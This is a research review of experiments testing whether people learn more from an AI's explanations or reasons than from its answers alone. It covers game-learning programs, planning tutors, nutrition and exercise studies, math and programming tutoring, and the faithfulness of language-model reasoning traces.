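Donald Michie set the standard for such experiments. His *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2* (1982) named intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy and speed. In 1988 he proposed three criteria, which are summarised in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules.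 The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach those rules to a person, who then does better than they would by studying the data alone.

A program can meet the strong criterion and still teach people very little. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. Anyone could read these trees line by line, but they were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

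### A rule that students could not find

Muggleton and colleagues claim the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They invented a small chemistry in which one substance turns into another through a reaction called q1 or q2. Students saw a list of these reactions and ten pairs of substances, each pair marked as exothermic or not. From examples like these, a program called Metagol learned four rules. Under one, the pair X and Y is exothermic if q1 turns X into some substance Z and q2 turns Z into Y. The other three cover the remaining combinations of q1 and q2, so together the four rules mean that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row turn the first substance into the second.

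The participants were 43 students of cognitive science who knew some logic programming. Of the 22 who first looked for the rule themselves, 13 wrote something down and one got it right. The 21 who didn't find it averaged 1.76 on a set of questions before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Practice with the questions can't explain this improvement, because another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33 on their first attempt. By comparison, students in an earlier experiment who recognised the same relation in a family tree, where it means "grandparent", averaged 6.56.

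It is less clear whether the students learned the rule. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehension as the ability to use a program "without further sight" of it. But in their earlier experiment the program appeared again beside the first question, and the chemistry experiment used an equivalent questionnaire, so the students could probably consult the rules as they answered. If so, the result shows that people can follow a rule they couldn't have found, but not that they can use it unaided.

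### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Ai and colleagues tested people after taking the explanations away, and found that explanations can also do harm. They taught people noughts and crosses, disguised as a different game because most adults already play it well. In this Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources. A player wins by taking all the territories on an island, or three with the same resource. Each island or resource corresponds to a winning line in noughts and crosses, and the games are otherwise the same.

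A program called MIPlain learned how the first player can win, from games it had won and games it had failed to win. The researchers gave it one useful idea in advance, the *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rules, put into words, are these:

| Position | Rule |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none |
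| Win in three moves | Make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two moves |

In this example of the two-move rule, the squares of an ordinary board are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. X has squares 1 and 4, O has 2 and 7, and it is X's turn. X takes the centre, square 5, which gives him two pairs, one that he can complete at square 6 and one at square 9. O has no pair, so he can't win at once, and he can block only one of X's. By counting pairs, X can see that he will win, whereas without the idea of a pair he would have to find a winning answer to each of O's four possible replies.

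The three-move rule applies one move earlier, when X has only square 1 and O only square 2. If X takes 4, O has to block at 7, and they reach the position above. If X takes 9 instead, he also makes exactly one pair, but O blocks it in the centre and gets a pair of his own, on 2 and 5. X then has to block, and with good play the game is a draw. Someone who remembers only the first part of the rule, "make one pair", can't tell the winning move from the drawing one.

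Participants learned the rules of the game and what a pair is, and then chose moves in fifteen positions. For training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and found out which was right. One group got only this feedback. The other group also saw the rule in words, applied to the position, with pictures showing why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. Everyone then chose moves in the original fifteen positions again, rotated or reflected, with no explanations.

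The main results come from people recruited online. Ai and colleagues excluded those with very high or very low scores on the first test, leaving 29 in each group. Explanations made no difference in the one-move positions. In the two-move positions, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). In the three-move positions, the scores of people who had seen explanations fell (p = 0.005).

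### Why a correct rule might do harm

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a *cognitive window*. A rule has to be short enough for a person to learn, and applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it.

They treat learning as a search among all the rules a person might form. If a rule has *n* clauses, the number of possibilities is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

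where *m* is the number of sentence patterns a clause can follow, *p* the number of basic ideas it can mention, and *j* the most conditions it can contain. For the Island Game these are 4, 2 and 2, so the formula comes to 32ⁿ. With two clauses there are about a thousand possible rules, and with four about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives 34 billion. From what participants wrote about their moves, Ai and colleagues estimate that people recruited online could manage two clauses and university students four.

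For the second condition, they count the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A board takes 10, one for the board itself and one for each square. Finding a single legal move takes 34, with 12 for the question (the board and an unknown next board), 21 for the two boards once the move is known, and 1 for the answer. The total therefore rises quickly when a player looks several moves ahead, and counting pairs avoids some of this increase. The one-move rule doesn't lower the total, since a player has to look for a line he can complete whether or not anyone has explained the rule to him.

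This account fits the results, but it would fit them less well if Ai and colleagues had fixed the limits beforehand instead of estimating them from participants in the same experiments. The number of clauses is also a crude measure of difficulty. Metagol's chemistry rules had four clauses, but a student who notices that they mean "two reactions in a row" has only one thing to remember.

The evidence for harm is also thin. Ai and colleagues had run three earlier trials of undisguised noughts and crosses with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and people recruited online, and found no consistent effect of explanations. A fifth sample, of students playing the Island Game, was too small to be useful, with only nine people in the analysis, two of them in the group without explanations. Because the researchers tested three kinds of position, a standard correction would require a p-value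 below 0.017, which only the harm meets. However, that p-value seems to come from comparing the explained group with its own earlier score, and attributing the harm to the explanations requires a comparison with the other group. Ai and colleagues do state that the explained group ended up significantly worse than people who learned unaided.

Few participants seem to have absorbed a whole rule. Thirty people recruited online wrote down their reasons for some of their moves, mostly ones they had got wrong or hesitated over. For two-move positions, the group given explanations described the rule well in 2 of 37 answers, and the other group in 1 of 33. For three-move positions, nobody in either group did. Most of those who had just studied the rules therefore either had only part of them in mind or couldn't express what they knew.

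### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too long, a teacher can break it up. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, a method computers use to put items in order. Their participants had no programming background. The teaching materials used fruits that looked alike but differed in weight, and a balance scale for comparing two at a time.

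*Merging* combines two rows that are each in order. You compare the first item of each row, take the lighter one, and repeat until one row is empty, then add the rest of the other. Merge sort is repeated merging. Given the weights 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it first merges neighbours into the pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It then merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, and finally merges that row with 1–3.

The program that learned these rules needed five clauses to describe sorting from scratch, but only three if it already had a rule for merging. Novices who learned merging first also understood sorting better than those who learned sorting first, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into parts. People who had also studied explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

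The three-move rule in the Island Game could be taught the same way, since it contains the two-move rule. A player who had practised the two-move rule until they recognised such positions at sight would only need to learn the first move and the forced reply. The Island Game experiment gave people nine training positions for all three rules, probably too few to develop that recognition.

### Feedback on plans and feedback on choices

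Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, ran the controlled experiments that come closest to comparing reasoning with moves. Participants moved a spider three steps through a web, starting from the centre. Every location hid a reward or a loss, which participants could reveal by paying $1 to click on it. The researchers recorded which locations each person clicked before choosing a route, and in what order, so they could observe the planning separately from the choice.

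A location held plus or minus 2 or 4 at the first step, plus or minus 4 or 8 at the second, and plus or minus 24 or 48 at the third, with each value at a given step equally likely.

It is better to click first on a location at the end of the route, though many people start with the nearest ones. Suppose you can click only once. A third-step location has a one in four chance of holding $24 and a one in four chance of holding $48. If you find a loss, you can take another route and expect to break even. The click is therefore worth (24 + 48)/4 − 1, or $17. By the same reasoning, a click on a first-step location is worth (2 + 4)/4 − 1, or 50 cents.

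In the real task people could click as often as they liked. Callaway and colleagues therefore had a program calculate Q(b, c), the long-run value of making click *c* when the person knows *b*. It works backwards from the final decision, as the builders of endgame databases do. The best strategy checks the final locations first and, as soon as one of them shows 48, goes straight there. The program can also put a price on each mistake:

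loss(b, c) = (value of the best available click) − Q(b, c)

One group received feedback on their planning. After each click, the tutor made them wait for a time that depended on this loss, and highlighted the clicks that would have been better. A second group received feedback on their route, such as that they should have gone left. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a closely related experiment in which route feedback also came with a wait that grew with the size of the mistake. A third group practised without feedback. Everyone then solved the same new problems without the tutor.

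The scores below run from 0 for a random route to 100 for the best strategy, or a close approximation to it. Each experiment had different participants.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on the route | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Larger problem with five steps | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Larger problem, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with equal amounts at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
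| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first four tests, feedback on planning was significantly better than both alternatives, while feedback on the route was hardly better than no feedback. In the first experiment, people who had received feedback on planning started at the end of the web on 98% of test problems, compared with about 65% in the other two groups. This difference in strategy accounted for the whole improvement, and people retained it in the test the next day.

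It transferred less well to a problem that looked different. In the road-trip task, people had to find a cheap route to a city with an airport by looking up hotel prices. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it was again best to start at the end. Almost everyone who had received feedback on planning started there in training, but on the road trips they did so only 46% of the time, compared with 39% after feedback on the route. The two groups' scores differed by 3.4 points, which could easily be chance.

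### How far the comparison carries over to Go

Unlike the Go and grandmaster studies, these experiments compared feedback on people's choices with feedback on the steps that led to them. That was the main difference between the groups, which practised on the same problems and then took the same test without help. On the first four tests, people learned more from feedback on the steps.

The task favours that result, though. The amounts change with every web, so knowing that you should have gone left in one doesn't help you with the next, and only the way of planning can be reused. In Go, by contrast, a player can reuse a good corner sequence in later games.

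The participants also learned a strategy that a person can carry out, whereas no professional Go player could carry out KataGo's search. Callaway and colleagues' program found the best strategy for a planner who pays for every piece of information, and each step of that strategy is a click the participant could have made.

Another experiment separated the two parts of the tutor's feedback, the wait and the message about better clicks. People who received both scored 87.5, compared with 77.7 for the wait alone, 71.8 for the message alone, and 75.8 for neither. The message by itself is the closest thing in these experiments to showing people how an expert plans, and it did no better than practice alone.

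Judging from the published intervals, the 15.7-point gap between both parts and the message alone is nearly three times its standard error, so the wait clearly mattered. The 9.8-point gap between both parts and the wait alone is about 1.9 times its standard error, so it is less certain that the message added anything. Callaway and colleagues conclude that both parts are critical, which slightly overstates the evidence. A likely reason the wait mattered is that people can ignore a message with no penalty, whereas a wait penalizes a bad habit.

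Participants didn't necessarily understand why the strategy worked. In another experiment, they kept using it in a setting where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues take this as evidence that people had learned a concrete procedure rather than gained insight into the structure of the problem. They consider it important to teach people when a strategy applies before anyone uses such tutors in real life.

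### From a strategy to a set of instructions

*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier method that turned a planning strategy into a logical formula and displayed it as a flowchart. To use the flowchart, a person has to think of a possible click and then check whether the strategy allows it, so it doesn't help someone who has no idea where to click.

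They compared the flowchart with step-by-step instructions for the same strategy, which they wrote by hand for this first test. The 42 participants didn't know what the task was about and only had to follow the directions. With the instructions, 85% of their clicks fitted the strategy, compared with 69% with the flowchart, and a problem took 21 seconds instead of 32. The form of an explanation can therefore matter a good deal even when its content doesn't change.

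Becker and colleagues then developed an algorithm that automatically turns the formula into instructions. For the road trip, the instructions were to look up the most distant hotels first and stop after checking them all or finding the lowest possible price. In a second task, people could look at up to three interest rates before choosing the cheapest of three mortgages, and the instructions were to look at the long-term rates.

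Among 109 participants, 47% of those without instructions chose the cheapest mortgage, compared with 81% of those with them. Instructions also raised the average road-trip score from 237 to 276 points. They stayed on the screen throughout, so these results only measure performance with the aid. Becker and colleagues say they don't know whether people would do better afterwards without it, or whether they understood why the advice was good or just complied. Many did not follow the advice. On the road trips, only about half the clicks made by people with instructions fitted the strategy.

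The instructions are also incomplete. Becker and colleagues say their method simplifies the original strategy and loses some of it at each stage.

### What this means for experts

The explanations that helped in these studies gave people a procedure that they could carry out in full and that was better than what they would have done otherwise, such as checking final locations first or counting pairs. The one-move rule in the Island Game was easy to carry out but no better than common sense, so it made no difference. The three-move rule was correct and would have been an improvement, but people seem to have remembered only part of it.

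Half a rule can be worse than none if it replaces a person's own attempt to look ahead. Nobody has tested this directly. One could do so with positions like the one above, by counting how often people who have studied the rule choose square 9, which fits only its first part, and comparing them with people who haven't. And even a usable procedure isn't always enough, since the planning tutor's message described one and taught nothing measurable without the wait. (Becker and colleagues mention later tutors that successfully taught planning with video demonstrations, so a penalty may not always be necessary.)

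Experts can probably use longer rules than these participants could, because they have learned to treat many details as a single idea. A strong player sees a double threat as one pattern, while a beginner has to check each line. The estimates of four clauses for university students and two for the online group hint at such differences, though neither group was expert. But experts also have good methods of their own, so a new rule adds less. Ai and colleagues give the adults' existing skill as one reason their trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no effect.

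To help a Go professional, a rule would have to improve on judgement that took decades to acquire and be short enough to apply during a timed game. None of these methods has produced such a rule. MIPlain's rules depend on the idea of a pair, which people supplied, and Callaway and colleagues needed a problem small enough for a program to solve exactly. Go has no short list of basic ideas from which to build the rules, and no exact solution to check them against.

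## Evidence from medicine, study and language models

Outside games, a useful reason can be very short. Someone who learns that avocados are high in fat can use that fact at any later meal, without having to work through sequences of moves or improve on decades of practice. Diet, mathematics and programming are therefore easier areas than Go for testing whether people learn more from an AI's reasons than from its answers. Few participants in the experiments below were experts, but the samples were often much larger than in the chess studies, and the most useful experiments tested people afterwards without help.

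### Choosing between two meals

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact about food, and each fact came up in three questions spread through the quiz. The first measured what the person already knew. The second came with some form of help. The third had no help and tested what the person had learned.

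Some of the help came from a "Meal Assistant", which the researchers introduced as an experimental computer system that was right most of the time. In fact they had simulated it, and it was always right. They measured learning as a share of the improvement still open to each person:

learning = (score on third questions − score on first questions) / (1 − score on first questions)

Someone who got half of the first questions right and three-quarters of the third would score 0.5. (If a person's score fell, the researchers divided the drop by the earlier score instead.)

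| Help with the second question | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the person's answer | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Verdict and reason | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.320 |
| Recommendation and reason, before choosing | 0.206 | | |
| Recommendation and reason, after a first choice | | 0.121 | |
| Reason only, before choosing | | | 0.342 |

People chose between only two meals, so they could tell from a verdict of "Not quite" that the other meal was right. The first row therefore shows how much they learned from answers alone, and the second row shows how much they learned from answers with reasons. Adding reasons roughly doubled the learning, and the difference was statistically significant in all three experiments.

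When the Meal Assistant recommended a meal and gave the reason, people made better choices at the time but learned no more than when they were told only whether their own choice was right. When it gave only a reason, such as that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, they learned about as much as when they were told whether their choice was right and why. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that someone given the answer can accept it without thinking further, but someone given only the reason must work out which meal it favours.

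This is plausible, but no single experiment compared a reason alone with a reason and a recommendation. Reasons alone beat the bare verdict by 0.204 in the third experiment, and recommendations with reasons beat it by 0.017 in the first. The gap between these two figures is a little more than twice its standard error, judging roughly from the published test statistics. The displays also differed, with green arrows pointing to the reason in one experiment and to the recommended meal in the other. However, Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with a new sample and got the same result.

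The second experiment's result is harder to explain. People chose a meal, saw the Meal Assistant's recommendation and reason, and could then change their minds. They learned only about a third as much as the people in the second row of the table, who had also tried the question themselves before reading a reason. One difference is that those people got a verdict when they were wrong, while the Meal Assistant only recommended a different meal. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback more carefully than optional advice, or may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reason. A Go professional knows that KataGo is much stronger than he is, so he probably treats its recommendation of a different move more like a verdict.

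The quiz took about six minutes, so these results don't show what people remember a month later. The participants also had no special knowledge of nutrition, and Gajos and Mamykina accept that experts making important decisions might engage more deeply with an AI's reasons. Motivation seems to matter too, since participants who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from reasons alone than the others did (0.388 compared with 0.255).

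### Explaining why one choice is better than another

People can read an explanation carefully and still not learn what they got wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that address the mistake a person would probably make.

Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for an invented character. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and its indoor group setting. A *contrastive* explanation starts with the choice many people would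 make and compares pilates with it: resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility.

To generate the contrast, a program has to predict the mistake. It scores each exercise with a weighted sum of features, using one set of weights learned from an expert's rankings and another from ordinary people's choices. The exercise that scores highest on the expert's weights is the recommendation. The predicted human choice is whichever of the others scores highest on ordinary people's weights. For each feature, the program then calculates

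difference = expert's weight × (feature score of the recommendation − feature score of the predicted choice)

Suppose, for illustration, that the difference is 1.2 for flexibility, −0.4 for muscle and zero for everything else. GPT-4 then writes the explanation from those two features alone. The method needs a score made up of features that people can name. Stockfish once used such a score, but the networks of AlphaZero and KataGo do not.

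Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups and kept 628 for the analysis. Everyone answered five questions alone, fourteen with the help assigned to their group, and five more alone. The scores in the table are adjusted for differences in performance on the first five.

| Help with the fourteen questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
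| Recommendation contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations, though the gap of 8 percentage points is less than half a question out of five. Ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no help, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Contrasts with the person's own choice did not work best, even though they address the mistake that person actually made, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance.

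No group saw recommendations without reasons, so we can't tell how much people would have learned from the fourteen recommendations alone. But at least some people in the groups with ordinary and predicted-choice explanations must have read the reasoning, because both groups saw the same recommendations and one would have had little reason to do better than the other if everyone had ignored the explanations.

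They didn't read it very critically. The AI was wrong on four of the fourteen questions, and on those, people gave its answer about 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Some would have made the same choice without help, because the AI suggested the exercise that ordinary people were predicted to favour.

Doctors who read medical images would be a better test of how experts learn, but studies of them usually measure accuracy while the AI is switched on. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an exception from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain the drop. It also can't separate the effect of seeing answers from the effect of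 seeing reasons, because such systems typically mark suspicious spots without giving reasons. If AI did cause the drop, seeing the marked spots did not make doctors better at finding them on their own.

Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians would prefer explanations that compare a recommendation with the existing standard of care, but clinicians wouldn't necessarily learn more from these explanations. In the exercise study, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

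### Worked solutions in mathematics

The most direct comparison between answers alone and answers with reasons comes from mathematics. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people practise high-school problems and then solve similar ones without help. Their first experiment had about 1,200 participants. Some saw only the correct answers to the practice problems, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Some tried each problem before seeing the answer, and others saw the answer first.

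Suppose a practice problem asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 40 miles an hour and returns at 60. The answer-only group learns that it is 48. GPT-4's standard explanation might give the formula 2ab/(a + b). The researchers also used a customised version of GPT-4 that suggested easier strategies, such as making up a value for a missing number. If the town is 120 miles away, the car takes three hours to get there and two to come back, so it covers 240 miles in five hours. (The problem is invented, but Kumar and colleagues describe explanations of both kinds.)

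People who saw explanations did better on the later test than people who saw only answers. The benefit was greatest for those who had tried the problems first, but those who hadn't also benefited. The customised explanations may have worked slightly better than the standard ones.

Many participants had evidently read the reasoning. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, which comes from an educational technology company, about half of those who saw explanations later used the strategies from them on the test. Of those who saw only answers, 72% guessed or did something else.

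This large randomised experiment, which tested people unaided, is good evidence that reasons can teach people more than answers. But the conditions were favourable. The strategies were short enough to remember and use in full, though a mathematician would have learned nothing from them, and the test used the same types of problem after a one-minute break.

In the meal experiments, by contrast, people learned nothing extra when they received a recommendation and a reason together before choosing. This may be because Kumar and colleagues gave people practice problems, which are meant to teach, while the meal questions were a quiz with advice available. Another possible reason is that following a worked solution takes some effort, whereas people can read a sentence about avocados without taking it in.

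When people can get a complete solution on request, many don't study it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton describes the three groups. One practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. PsyPost reports that the trial covered four ninety-minute sessions.

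When the researchers took GPT Base away, the students who had used it got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". They had taken the answers, although they could have asked the chatbot to explain any step. GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but that doesn't mean students learned more from its hints than from a textbook.

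*Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduate statistics, points in the same direction, but its evidence is much weaker. On a quiz without help, students who had used a language model in a guided way scored 16 points higher than those who had used it without restrictions, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 33 points. The researchers grouped students by how they had behaved, so more diligent students may have chosen the guided approach and would have done better anyway.

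Students can also produce the reasons themselves. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), 92 calculus students studied in three groups. One group solved practice problems, 59 each on average. A second group also wrote explanations, and a language model told them which parts to revise. They saw a reference explanation only after two unsuccessful attempts. This group got through only 17 problems on average, but improved about as much as the first group on a test of similar problems, by about 9 percentage points. The third group chose explanations from a menu, did 44 problems, and improved by 6 points.

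### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people closer to experts. Its 52 participants programmed regularly in Python, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could read their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

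The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01) and didn't finish significantly faster. The paper calls this a 17% difference, but it is 15% of the available points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, puts the averages at about 50% with AI and 65% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had more practice at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

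Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
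| Had it check or debug their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows scored 69% on average, and the twelve in the last three rows scored 33%. But they chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts may be more curious or better programmers to begin with. The gap therefore doesn't show that people learned more because they asked for reasons instead of taking the code.

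Even the good patterns show little benefit from the AI's reasons. Their average of 69% is only about four points above the group with no AI, and with twelve people that difference could easily be chance. Asking for explanations may have prevented a loss, but there is no sign in these figures that people learned more from a model that explained Trio than from working on the tasks alone.

Of the 25 people whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, so at least eight of the twelve low scorers must have done so. Asking for an explanation evidently isn't enough if the person then lets the assistant do the rest of the work. People may have relied on the assistant more because everyone was told to finish as fast as possible. An expert who studies a program to learn from it has no such reason to hurry.

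*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found the same sort of loss on a later test. Students wrote C programs with or without AI, then tried to recall a line of their own code. Two days later, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Those without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so some of the difference may come from extra time with the code.

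The loss also appears outside programming. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading. People did better while they had AI help, but did worse and gave up more often once they had to work alone. These trials compare AI help with no help, so they don't show whether the answers or the explanations were responsible. They do suggest that getting help too soon can leave people less able to work alone, and good explanations would have to make up for that.

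### What a language model's reasoning text shows

Many language models now write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. It reads like the rough notes of a person who tries a method, finds a mistake and starts again. If the trace shows how the model solved a problem, an expert who failed to solve it could learn the method from the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that most frontier models show users either the trace itself or a substitute, such as a summary or an explanation written afterwards.

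The trace is more closely connected to the answer than a highlighted square on a chessboard is to a move. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from everything written so far, so the trace can affect the answer. But each calculation involves a huge number of internal values that the reader doesn't see, and the network may use these to reach the answer by a different route from the one the text describes. Leela Zero's line of play doesn't have this problem because it is part of the search.

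Training doesn't necessarily make a model's written reasoning match the computation behind its answer. As in AlphaZero's training, developers often reward the model for a correct final answer, not for steps that a reader could follow. Valmeekam (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that further reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, made solutions more accurate without making the reasoning traces more valid. The length of a trace also had little to do with how much computation the problem required.

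*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined the same question with school mathematics, where researchers can check the steps. The models had learned from valid traces and had no incentive to conceal anything. On familiar problems, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which required longer reasoning than those in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid ones. The researchers also trained models on traces from unrelated problems. These models still solved 82% of familiar problems without ever writing a valid trace.

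An invalid trace may still be faithful, for example if a model makes two errors that cancel out and the trace records both. A trace can also be valid but unfaithful, if the model got the answer some other way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* states that its experiments don't measure faithfulness. But a student learning a method from the trace needs the steps to be right, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that they are.

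Researchers have asked people to rate a model's reasoning traces, or to judge its answers while seeing those traces. There seems to be no experiment in which people study a model's traces and then solve new problems alone.

People's ratings of AI reasoning traces suggest that raw traces would make poor lessons. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found traces from the model DeepSeek R1 harder to interpret than summaries or explanations of those traces. They found it easiest to follow algorithm-generated traces that were known to be correct.

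Better displays can make reasoning traces easier to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) presents traces as interactive visualisations, and its users could distinguish the model's strategies and notice redundant steps. One user said that trust "comes from understanding how it got this result". That is sensible if the trace describes how the model actually got the result, but if it doesn't, a clearer display could make people more confident in a false account.

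In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, explanations that argued for an answer made it harder for people to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Of the displays tested, only a "dual" explanation, which argued both sides, reduced false trust compared with giving no explanation. The contrastive explanations in the exercise study also mentioned an alternative, but they favoured the AI's choice, and people accepted its mistakes as often as before.

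### Learning from an unfaithful explanation

People can learn from an explanation that doesn't describe any computation. The Meal Assistant was a simulation, so its sentence about avocados couldn't describe how a program had chosen a meal. But the sentence was true of avocados, and people learned from such sentences even though they weren't faithful to any program's reasoning.

People can learn from an explanation even when it contains mistakes. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed some people explanations with arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers. These people learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer.

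The problem about the car suggests why. Suppose the explanation uses a made-up distance of 120 miles to the town, but mistakenly gives the return trip as three hours instead of two. The resulting average speed of 40 miles an hour is wrong. But making up a distance is a sound strategy, and a reader who remembers it can solve the next problem.

A bad method that happens to give the right answer is more dangerous, because the learner gets no warning. If a car drives for one hour at 40 miles an hour and one hour at 60, its average speed is 50. An explanation that says to average the two speeds gets this practice problem right, but the same method gives 50 instead of 48 on the original problem. The model may even have solved the practice problem by a sound method and then written down the wrong one. False reasons in language models' chess commentary carry a similar risk.

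Faithfulness matters more when an AI has learned something that no person knows. A nutritionist can check whether avocados are high in fat, but nobody can look up a new principle that a Go program has found. The main reason to believe it is that the program plays so well. If KataGo wins partly because its network has learned to value a certain shape, its victories are evidence that the shape is valuable. They are much weaker evidence for a reason that a language model has attached to KataGo's moves, because KataGo didn't need that reason to win.

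An expert can sometimes test a reason without knowing where it came from. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a Go player can remove a stone from the board and see whether the win rates change as the reason predicts. A radiologist has fewer options. If a model's explanation mentions the ragged edge of a shadow on a scan, but the model responded to something else in the image, she can't scan the same patient with a smooth-edged shadow to find out. She might look for ragged edges in hundreds of patients before the confirmed diagnoses showed that the rule was wrong.
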